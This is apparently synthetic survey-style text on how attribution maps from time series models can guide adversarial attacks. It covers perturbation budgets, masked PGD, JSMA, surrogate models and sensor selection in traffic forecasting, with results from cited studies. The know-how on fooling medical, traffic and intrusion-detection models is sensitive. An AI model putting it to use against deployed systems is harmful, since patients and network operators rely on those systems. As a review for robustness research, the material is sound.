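# Using explanations of time series and sensor models to guide adversarial attacks

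## Time series models, adversarial perturbations and attribution methods

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage across a patient's chest, the speed of cars passing a road sensor, or the number of packets crossing a network each second. Neural networks use time series to diagnose patients, predict demand and raise alarms. An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to make a model err. An attribution method scores the parts of an input by how much they contributed to the model's output, usually so that a person can check the model's work. The parts that score highest seem to be the ones worth tampering with, but how far this holds depends on exactly what the scores measure and on what the attacker may change.

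### Series as tables, and three tasks

Most papers write a time series as a table with one row per time step (the moment of a reading) and one column per channel (a measured variable or sensor). *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) writes a series with $T$ time steps and $D$ channels as $x \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times D}$, where $x_{t,d}$ is the reading of channel $d$ at time step $t$. A bedside monitor that logs heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen every hour for two days produces a 48 × 3 table, or 144 readings. A single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) has one column but far more rows. The recordings used in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) have 2,049 time steps and last about eight seconds each.

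A classification model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes and predicts the most probable one. For instance, Suh and colleagues' model classifies an ECG as normal or as one of two kinds of premature heartbeat.

A forecasting model predicts the next $H$ time steps from the last $L$, as when a utility estimates tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) describe in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* how the input window slides forward one step at a time, so that a single reading appears in up to $L$ successive inputs.

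Intrusion and anomaly detectors flag departures from normal behaviour, such as a burst of connections to an office server at three in the morning. Formally, this is often classification with two classes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that such detectors need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and that pursuing both together leaves them open to manipulation.

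### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a table of the same shape as $x$, and the model receives $x + \delta$ in place of $x$. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, steered large pretrained forecasting models towards flipped trends and slow drifts. Every attack limits $\delta$ with a perturbation budget, because without one an attacker could trivially succeed by swapping in another patient's recording.

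A size limit, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, caps the largest change to any cell and leaves the attacker free to touch all of them. A count limit, $\|\delta\|_0 \le k$, caps the number of altered cells and on its own leaves the size of each change open. Both came over from work on images, where *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists them, along with ordinary Euclidean distance, as the three measures in wide use. Zhang and colleagues argue that series need both limits at once, and define the set of allowed perturbations as

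$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where $L$ is the length of the input and $r$ the share of time steps that the attacker may touch. Their series have a single channel. With several channels it matters a good deal what $k$ counts. In the bedside table, 48 altered cells could be one sensor for two days or all three sensors for 16 hours, and an attacker who controls only one sensor can't do the second.

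When $r$ is below 1, the attacker has to choose which time steps to alter. Searching through all positions takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues alter the last $rL$ time steps by default. They chose these because they found that models are more vulnerable to changes close to the start of the forecast. This rule needs no attribution method, which makes it a fair baseline for attacks that use one.

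Changing fewer time steps also has drawbacks. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on energy forecasts, compares its usual attack, which changes every time step, with a sparse attack that changes 40% of them. The sparse attack had to change each of those time steps more to do nearly as much damage, and the detector caught slightly more of the sparse attacks than of the full ones.

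The standard method for filling a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case on images. With $i$ counting iterations, the update is

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{(i)}),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

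Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct output, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse) and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient gives the direction to move each cell to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient and discards its size, so every cell with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings the result back inside the budget. For a size limit, it clips each cell's change to between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired output and steps in the opposite direction. Attacks on forecasts use the same formula with the squared forecasting error as the loss.

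Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. That evidence applies to attacks with a limit on the size of the changes. When the limit is on the number of cells changed, the hard part is choosing which cells to change, and the sign step gives little basis for ranking them because it moves cells by equal amounts. The attacker can choose the cells beforehand with a mask, an array that marks which cells the attack may change.

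### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradients, which few outsiders have. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may have data that resemble the training data. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests.

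A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time and observing the output. For a 2,049-step ECG, this takes 2,049 queries plus one for the original input, and PGD uses a new gradient at every iteration. According to NIST, more efficient search methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for a whole attack. One practical reason to use an attribution is that it could give the attacker a short list of promising input values to perturb, which would reduce the number of queries further.

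The alternative is for the attacker to train a surrogate model, attack it with full white-box access, and use the resulting perturbations against the real target. This works to the extent that models trained for the same task share weaknesses. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacking models in real time, cites earlier evidence that perturbations transfer between time-series classifiers. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the surrogate should have the same training set as the target and, ideally, a similar architecture, conditions that are hard for an outsider to meet. An attacker who also takes attributions from the surrogate needs the ranking of the cells to transfer as well.

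All of these attacks change the input to a trained model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons some of the training data so that the model errs only when a chosen trigger is present, and later supplies an input that contains the trigger.

### How attribution methods produce a map

An attribution method takes a model, an input and one chosen output, and returns a score for each cell of the input, so the result is another $T \times D$ table. Signed scores show whether each cell raised or lowered the output, while unsigned scores show only the strength of its effect.

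**Gradient saliency** is the derivative of the output with respect to each cell, usually taken as an absolute value. A single backward pass computes the whole map, but this requires a differentiable network and access to its parameters. PGD uses nearly the same quantity, the derivative of the loss, so gradient saliency is the attribution method closest to the attack.

**Integrated Gradients** answers an objection to saliency. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that a gradient can vanish at an input that plainly mattered. Their example is the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero although $x$ accounts for the entire output. Their method averages the gradient along a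 straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual one, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, da,$$

where $F$ is the output of interest. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The method needs the same access as saliency and between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

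For an attacker with a tight $\epsilon$, however, the zero from saliency is useful in this example and the full credit from Integrated Gradients is misleading, because at $x = 2$ no change smaller than 1 affects the output. An input can contribute to an output even when small changes to it have no effect. Jang and colleagues find further problems with Integrated Gradients on time series. The usual baseline is all zeros, so the path shrinks the entire series at once. It therefore preserves the relation between one time step and the next, and it passes through inputs unlike anything in the training data.

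**SHAP values** come from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players who share out the prediction. If $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(Q)$ the output to expect when only the inputs in $Q$ are known, the score of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{Q \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|Q|!\,(|N|-|Q|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(Q \cup \{j\}) - v(Q)\big],$$

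the average effect of adding $j$ over all orders in which the inputs could arrive. With 144 cells there are $2^{144}$ subsets, so practical versions approximate. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. It needs nothing but queries, and that puts it within reach of a black-box attacker. Deep SHAP is faster but needs the network's internals. Both have to fill the "absent" cells with something, and the usual shortcut assumes that the inputs are independent of each other. Consecutive readings of a heart rate obviously aren't.

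**Grad-CAM** works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the series. It weights each detector's activations in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to them, sums the weighted activations across detectors, sets negative values to zero and stretches the resulting map to the length of the input. In a network that convolves along time only, the first layer normally mixes the channels, so the map has one score per time step and can't show which sensor mattered.

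**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it, until it reaches the input cells. It needs every weight and activation, and a sharing rule for each kind of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different relevance maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. A surrogate model might therefore yield a different map from the target's even if it imitates the target's behaviour perfectly.

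**Learned-mask explainers** train a separate network to explain the model. According to *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), TimeX trains a second, interpretable model to behave consistently with the original. Its successor *TimeX++* (2024) trains an extractor that outputs a $T \times D$ mask of zeros and ones. One penalty discourages disconnected selections, and another keeps the original model's prediction on the explained version close to its prediction on the full series. Training requires a collection of example series and, in practice, gradients through the original model. Once trained, the explainer needs little compute to produce a map for a new series.

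### Where series differ from images

Most of these tools began with images, and three differences get in the way.

Neighbouring values in a time series are so closely correlated that an attribution method may attribute a prediction to either one. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows that even some methods designed for time series cannot separate a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate value. Attacks on forecasting models have a related problem. Su and colleagues note that conventional attacks perturb each window separately and so assign contradictory false values to the same reading. An attacker could not do this to real data, because each recorded reading has only one value.

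The channels of a time series often come from separate devices, which may be in different places, so controlling one gives an attacker no control over the others. The red, green and blue values of a pixel, by contrast, all come from one camera. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, warn that explainers borrowed from computer vision may overlook correlations between channels. In network data, the value of one channel also limits the possible values of others, and NIST cites two studies in which attacks designed for continuous data produced impossible traffic records.

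Finally, people notice spikes in a plotted series. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard attack on a photograph with one on a time series. The photograph looks unchanged, while the line plot shows obvious artefacts. The paper also cites a detector that caught such attacks with up to 97% accuracy on a public collection of series. An attack limited to a few changed values may go unnoticed in a picture, but under the same limit, changing isolated time steps of a smooth curve tends to produce a row of spikes.

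### Scores as targets

Researchers already evaluate explanations in a way that nearly tests whether attributions identify good targets for adversarial attacks. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, overwrite the highest-scoring time steps with noise or constant values and measure how much accuracy several classifiers lose. They include a random attribution map as a baseline and find that real explanations sometimes do worse. In one of their rankings, scaled from 0 for the worst map (the random one) to 1 for the known truth, a gradient-based variant of SHAP scored 0.06.

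A map that looks right to a person does not necessarily find the cells that most affect the model's output. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients marks needlessly large areas of a test series, while an extended TimeX++ marks the peaks that define the class. Yet when Jang and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring cells of intensive-care records one by one, the changes in the predicted risk of death added up to 0.342 for Integrated Gradients and 0.027 for TimeX++. Overwriting a cell is cruder than optimising a perturbation under a tight $\epsilon$, so even these results apply only partly to attacks. To show convincingly that attribution helps, a study has to compare it, on the same budget, with random positions or a fixed rule such as "the last few time steps".

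The other question is whether attackers can turn explanations against the people who rely on them. A hospital or network operator that displays an explanation beside each prediction may save an attacker the queries needed to find the sensitive parts of the input. If staff rely on the explanation to notice when something is wrong, an attacker also has a reason to falsify it along with the prediction.

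## From importance scores to a perturbation

The usual way to turn an attribution map into a mask is to rank the cells and keep the few with the highest scores. An ordinary attack then perturbs only those cells.

### Selecting, then perturbing

The attacker starts by computing a table of attributions $A$ for the input, from the target model or from a surrogate. The next step is to add up the scores over whatever the attacker can actually control. Someone who controls a single sensor for a long time wants one score per channel, and someone who can interfere with every sensor for a moment wants one per time step:

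$$s_d = \sum_t |A_{t,d}|, \qquad s_t = \sum_d |A_{t,d}|.$$

To score a segment, the attacker adds up $s_t$ over its time steps. The attacker should compare only segments of equal length, since longer ones accumulate higher scores. Absolute values matter here because signed scores can cancel. For example, a channel that raises a patient's predicted risk in the morning and lowers it equally in the evening has a signed total of zero, although an attacker could exploit it at either time.

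The attacker then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring units and builds a mask $M$ with ones in their cells and zeros everywhere else. PGD runs as before, except that the mask multiplies each step:

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha \, M \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{(i)}),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell and $\Pi_\epsilon$ enforces the size limit. If $\delta$ starts at zero outside the mask, it stays zero there. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) attacks traffic forecasts this way, selecting whole road sensors to perturb. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) works on images and lets the budget count groups of pixels, such as rows, columns or patches. In a table of readings, a column is a channel and a row is a time step, so the same kind of budget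 can limit the attack to two sensors or five time steps.

An attack can also perturb first and select afterwards. AAIM, a forecasting attack by Su and colleagues, perturbs every time step and then scores the time steps by masking them. It keeps the perturbation at the most important ones and restores the original readings elsewhere. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) similarly prunes attacks on images. Finding the smallest set of inputs that fools a classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, and searches often get stuck on a poor set. The method therefore starts from an attack that alters almost every value and learns a weight for each altered value, penalising the number of weights that stay above zero. In one example, the starting attack altered 150,523 colour values, and the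 pruned attack fooled the network by altering 4. Those four values can change much more than before, because only the valid range of a pixel limits them.

### What the restriction buys and costs

The clearest benefit to the attacker is having fewer devices to tamper with. Liu and colleagues point out that a traffic forecast may use hundreds of roadside sensors and thousands of GPS units in cars, which would be expensive and impractical to alter all at once.

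Altering fewer time steps also leaves fewer places where a person might notice a change. But an attacker who compensates with larger changes loses some of this advantage. The detector in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* compares subsamples of the input window with each other, and a subsample that happens to omit some heavily altered time steps resembles the others less.

The cost is easiest to see in a linear model, where each cell has a fixed slope $w_{t,d}$. Under a size limit $\epsilon$, the most that an attack can move the output is

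$$\epsilon \sum_{(t,d)\,:\,M_{t,d}=1} |w_{t,d}|,$$

so every excluded cell takes its own slope off the total. For a class of neural networks, Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound instead. The squared change in the model's last layer can't exceed a constant times $\epsilon^2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the number of altered sensors and the constant depends on the weights, the depth and the best-connected sensor in the road network. Cutting the number of sensors to a tenth therefore cuts the ceiling to a tenth, unless the attacker roughly triples $\epsilon$. The ceiling is the same for any $\eta$ sensors, so it gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. That reason has to come from the scores.

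### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The idea of choosing inputs by saliency is older than the case that Mądry and colleagues made for PGD. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced what researchers now call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of an input and a class. To push an image towards a target class $c$, JSMA gives pixel $j$ the score

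$$S_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_j} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{q \neq c} \dfrac{\partial F_q}{\partial x_j} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_j} \, \Big| \displaystyle\sum_{q \neq c} \dfrac{\partial F_q}{\partial x_j} \Big| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $F_q$ is the model's output for class $q$. A pixel scores only if brightening it raises the target class and lowers the other classes taken together. A mirror-image rule finds pixels to darken. If the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the target gains the others lose, and the score is simply the square of the target's gradient. The second factor adds information only when $F$ stands for the raw class scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities.

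Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a pixel with a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, which fails the second condition. Another pixel has −0.5 and −6, which fails the first. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both conditions. The attack fully brightens the best pair, drops any pixel that has reached the end of its range from the search, and recomputes the map for the altered image. It repeats these steps until the network predicts the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. On 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights but none of its training data.

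The computation needed to compare every pair of pixels grows with the square of the number of pixels. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients, one for lowering the current class and one for raising the others, and ranks single pixels by the normalised sum. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded 43.98% of the time with 8 altered pixels per image, compared with 43.79% for an untargeted version of JSMA that took about 35 times as long. Altering eight random pixels succeeded only 7.55% of the time. The random changes were nearly as large overall (1.42 against 1.53 in Euclidean distance), so size doesn't explain much of the gap. Raising the limit on altered pixels from 2 to 50 increased the attack's success rate from 26.0% to 69.5%.

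This is good evidence that gradients can find sensitive pixels in images. Other attribution methods may not work as well, because many of them measure something other than sensitivity.

### Contribution and sensitivity

Suppose a model takes three time steps as input and reports a fault when the score $3x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$ exceeds 1.6. The readings are $x = (0.1, 2, 1)$, so the score is 0.3 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.8 and the model reports a fault. An attacker wants to hide the fault by altering one time step. SHAP values with a baseline of zero are 0.3, 2 and 0.5, which rank step 2 first, while gradient saliency is 3, 1 and 0.5, which ranks step 1 first.

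| Altered step | SHAP value | Gradient | Score after lowering it by 0.5 | Score after resetting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.3 (fault hidden) | 2.5 (still reported) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 (still reported) | 0.8 (fault hidden) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.55 (still reported) | 2.3 (still reported) |

Contribution scores suit attacks that erase or replace inputs, and gradient saliency suits attacks that make small bounded changes. Step 2 contributes most of the score because its reading is large, so erasing it changes the score the most. Step 1 contributes little because its reading is small, but the model multiplies any change to it by three. An attacker who plans to replace readings with something other than zero should use those replacement values as the baseline for the contribution scores.

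Which of the two matters depends on the size limit. Hiding the fault requires lowering the score by at least 1.2, which means lowering step 1 by 0.4 or step 2 by 1.2. If the limit is between those values, only changing step 1 is enough. If it is looser, changing either step is enough. This assumes that $x_1$ can fall to −0.4. If the sensor can't read below zero, step 1 can fall by only 0.1, and with a size limit of 0.5, altering all three steps lowers the score only to 1.75. JSMA drops pixels that have reached the end of their range for the same reason.

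Switching from SHAP to Integrated Gradients would not change the scores here. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes two properties that the methods share. Their scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value (completeness), and in a model that sums separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own (linearity). For this model, the two properties fix the scores at 0.3, 2 and 0.5.

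*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same distinction with an investor who puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. After ten years, the first is worth 1.05 times the amount invested and the second is worth 10 times. The first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, but an extra dollar would return nearly ten times as much in the second. Ancona and colleagues name adversarial perturbation as one practical use for sensitivity scores.

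*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that one map can't show both how sensitive the output is to each input and how much each input contributes to the output total, using a function that equals $3x_1 + x_2$ throughout a region. A sensitivity map has to be identical at (2, 2) and (4, 4), where the slopes are the same, but the contributions must total 8 at the first point and 16 at the second. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) treats plain gradients as unsuitable for explaining individual predictions because they measure sensitivity and not effect. For an attacker with a small $\epsilon$, measuring sensitivity is an advantage.

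Some evidence from time series suggests that the best explanation method depends on how the input is changed. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, overwrote high-scoring time steps in 3,601 sensor recordings and counted how many predictions flipped. When they set single time steps to zero, Occlusion, which scores inputs by blanking them out, flipped the most predictions (2,029), while gradient saliency flipped 1,744. When they pushed whole segments to values below the normal range, saliency flipped 2,088 and Occlusion 1,639.

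This fits the example only loosely. Values outside the normal range are not small changes, and Kernel SHAP flipped 2,049 predictions on the same test, close to the count for saliency. Schlegel and Keim also overwrote up to three-quarters of each series, stopping earlier only if the prediction flipped. Many quite different combinations of method and replacement value flipped between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions, which suggests that the model puts almost any badly damaged series into the same class. If so, we can learn little from those counts about which time steps the methods chose.

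### Curvature, interactions and recomputing the scores

In the fault example, the slopes never change and the time steps never interact. Neither is true of neural networks, so both kinds of score are less reliable for them.

A gradient predicts exactly how a model's output will change only when the change in the input is infinitely small. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 increased the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the second input is close to zero, small changes to it barely affect the output, so saliency would rank it low, even though raising it by about 0.4 would flip the output.

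Contribution scores have a different weakness, since they depend on how the model behaves between the input and the baseline. Two models can differ completely near the input and still have the same scores if differences further away offset those near it. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to prove that, for any model class as flexible as an ordinary neural network, complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing whether the output rises or falls when an input rises slightly. A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the input either. The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, so a particular trained network may behave better, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They list two exceptions, linear models and infinitely small changes, and gradients are reliable in both.

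When inputs interact, the $k$ cells that rank highest individually may not be the best set of $k$ cells to attack. Suppose an alarm sounds when the higher of two temperature readings exceeds 50, and the sensors read 60 and 61. With a baseline of zero, the SHAP values for the higher reading are 30 and 31. Resetting either sensor alone leaves the alarm on, but the two values don't show that the attacker must reset both. Ancona and colleagues prove that the contribution methods they study, which give each input one number, can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only when the model behaves linearly. In one of their tests on a handwritten digit, removing the pixels that Occlusion ranked highest had more effect at first, but after about 20 removals, the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients had more effect.

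Recomputing the scores during the attack helps with both problems. In the alarm example, the gradient is initially 1 for the sensor that reads 61 and 0 for the other. A mask limited to one sensor selects the hotter one, and the attack stalls at 60. If the attack can change two sensors and recomputes the scores at that point, it selects the other sensor as well, because the gradient has moved there, and goes on to lower both. A two-sensor mask based only on the initial scores would have to choose its second sensor from those tied at zero. JSMA recomputes its saliency map after each pair of pixels for a similar reason.

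Sparse-PGD optimises the mask along with the perturbation. Zhong and Liu split the perturbation into a table of magnitudes $p$ and a mask $m$, with $\delta = p \odot m$. Each cell has a running score, and the mask selects the $k$ cells with the highest scores. At every iteration, the update to a cell's score depends on the gradient multiplied by the change currently planned for that cell, which is a first-order estimate of the change's effect. If the mask stays the same for three iterations without a successful attack, the method resets the scores to random values.

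Gradient-based attacks did not always beat random search in Zhong and Liu's tests, which allowed 20 altered pixels per CIFAR-10 image. On one network that others had trained to resist small changes, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 25.2% under an older method that takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result back to the allowed number of pixels. One version of Sparse-PGD lowered it to 9.0%, but Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered it to 6.1%. On another such network, Sparse-PGD did better, lowering accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 10.5% for Sparse-RS. On a network that Zhong and Liu had trained against Sparse-PGD, accuracy was 75.9% under Sparse-PGD and 36.2% under random search. Such searches usually take thousands of queries per input, but an attacker who can make that many may not need an attribution.

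### Controls for a fair test

A high success rate for an attack guided by attributions is weak evidence that the attributions helped, because PGD may cause most of the damage whichever inputs it perturbs. Liu and colleagues show, when introducing the traffic problem, that slightly altering a few randomly selected road sensors already makes the forecasts much worse. To find out whether using the scores leads to better targets, a study needs at least three comparisons.

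A random-selection control should pick the same number and kind of units as the attribution-guided attack, so that the study compares chosen channels with random channels rather than with scattered cells. It should also use the same optimiser and the same $\epsilon$. Because a single draw can be lucky or unlucky, the study should report an average over many. If the attacker could query the model, a stricter control uses as many queries as the attribution did and keeps its best draw.

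An attacker can also choose what to perturb with a simple rule that needs no attribution, such as altering the last few time steps, the largest readings, the most variable channel or, for sensors on a network, the sensor with the most connections. In the fault example, altering the largest reading selects step 2, as SHAP does. If an attribution beats random selection but only matches such a rule, the attacker could have done as well using the data alone.

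Comparing the masked attack with an unrestricted attack at equal budget shows how much the mask weakens it, but the result depends on which limit the study holds constant. If every cell of the fault example may change by up to 0.5, the unrestricted attack lowers the score by 2.25, while changing step 1 alone lowers it by 1.5. If instead the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may not exceed 0.5, the best unrestricted attack lowers the score by only 1.60, and the mask weakens the attack very little.

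## Choosing which sensors to alter in road and mobile networks

Forecasts of road speeds and mobile data demand use data from hundreds of devices across a city, but an attacker could realistically tamper with only a few. Both kinds of forecast are therefore good tests of whether attributions pick better targets than random selection or a simple rule. Researchers have ranked road sensors by gradient saliency, and base stations (the antenna sites that connect phones to a network) by several attribution methods.

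### Ranking road sensors by saliency

A false reading can affect forecasts well beyond the sensor's own road, because the model uses each sensor to predict speeds at others nearby. When Liu and colleagues altered a random 10% of the sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, forecasts for neighbouring sensors also became much less accurate. A sensor that many forecasts depend on should therefore be a better target than an isolated one, if the attacker can find it.

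Their main target is Graph WaveNet, a neural network that learns from the data which sensors help predict which others. It takes the last 12 speed readings from every sensor, taken five minutes apart, and forecasts the next 12. They used two public datasets, one from 325 sensors in the Bay Area and one from 207 in Los Angeles County.

The attacker wants to make the forecast worse but can't compute the loss, because the correct speeds lie in the future. Liu and colleagues substitute a surrogate label, which is the model's own forecast plus a little random noise:

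$$\tilde{y} = f(x) + u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon/10,\ \epsilon/10).$$

PGD then pushes the forecast away from its original value, which raises the true error as long as the original forecast was reasonably accurate. The noise is meant to vary the direction of the attack, but it also helps the attack start, because the squared error between a forecast and an exact copy of itself has a gradient of zero.

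To choose sensors, they first run PGD on all of them and compute the gradient of the loss at the altered inputs $x'$. They average the gradients over a batch of $B = 64$ input windows, set negative values to zero, and give each sensor a score equal to the length of what remains:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla_{x'_b}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'_b),\tilde y_b), \qquad s_d = \big\|\max(0,\, g_d)\big\|_2,$$

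where $g_d$ holds the averaged gradients for sensor $d$. They call this score time-dependent node saliency, since a sensor is a node in the road network and its score changes with the traffic. The attack selects the 10% of sensors with the highest scores and runs masked PGD on them.

The formula discards some information that an attacker could use. If lowering a sensor's reading would do the most damage, its gradients are negative and it scores zero, although PGD can lower readings as easily as raise them. Averaging also pulls a sensor's score toward zero when its gradients have opposite signs in different windows. When scores change over time, the attacker needs access to every sensor the method ever selects, which could be many more than 10%.

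Liu and colleagues scale speeds to between 0 and 1 and limit the change to each selected sensor's reading to $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is half the full range. If speeds run from 0 to 70 mph, the attack can change a reading by up to 35 mph, which an operator might well notice.

The table gives the forecasting errors in mph under a PGD attack on 10% of the sensors. Degree is a sensor's number of direct connections in the road network, and centrality measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other sensors.

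| Sensors selected by | Bay Area, mean absolute error | Los Angeles, mean absolute error | Los Angeles, root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.98 | 6.35 | 11.84 |
| Random selection | 4.99 | 7.89 | 13.27 |
| Degree | 4.91 | 7.90 | 13.37 |
| Centrality | 5.16 | 7.86 | 13.31 |
| Saliency | 6.13 | 7.72 | 13.67 |

Liu and colleagues describe the Bay Area result as a 67.8% degradation in performance, calculated as the rise in error divided by the error under attack, (6.133 − 1.975) / 6.133. Relative to the original error, the rise is 211%, so the error slightly more than tripled.

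In Los Angeles, choosing sensors by saliency caused a lower mean absolute error than choosing them at random, but a higher root-mean-square error. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors, so the saliency attack seems to have caused less error overall but more very bad forecasts. A variant of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raised the mean absolute error for saliency to 7.94, the highest of the ten attacks tested there. The lowest was 7.70, so the choice of sensors made little difference in Los Angeles.

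### How much the choice of sensors contributed

The Bay Area comparison between 6.13 and 4.99 changes two things at once. The saliency attack uses a version of PGD that applies the mask at every step, so it optimises the perturbation for the selected sensors alone. The other attacks use ordinary PGD, which apparently optimises a perturbation for all sensors and then keeps only the part that falls on the selected ones. Liu and colleagues also tested the other two combinations:

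| Bay Area, mean absolute error | Random sensors | Salient sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| PGD with the mask at every step | 5.90 | 6.13 |

With random sensors, the better optimiser raised the error from 4.99 to 5.90. Choosing sensors by saliency added 0.23, or about a fifth of the total gain. With ordinary PGD, the salient sensors were worse targets than random ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters more than the selection.

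The advantage of saliency also depended on what the attacker knew. When the attacker had the true future speeds, saliency raised the error to 6.47, compared with 6.17 for centrality and 6.15 for random selection. When the attacker had to plan on a surrogate model with a different architecture, saliency raised the error to 4.56 and random selection to 4.24, while centrality, which requires only the road map, did nearly as well as saliency at 4.49.

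Results also varied a lot between target models. On MTGNN, another model that learns the connections between sensors, PGD raised the Bay Area error to 14.96 with saliency and to 5.65 with the best of the simpler selection rules. On ASTGCN, which uses attention to weigh sensors and time steps, saliency and PageRank (a measure of importance in a network) both gave 5.26. Choosing sensors by saliency may therefore expose serious weaknesses in some models but offer little advantage in others.

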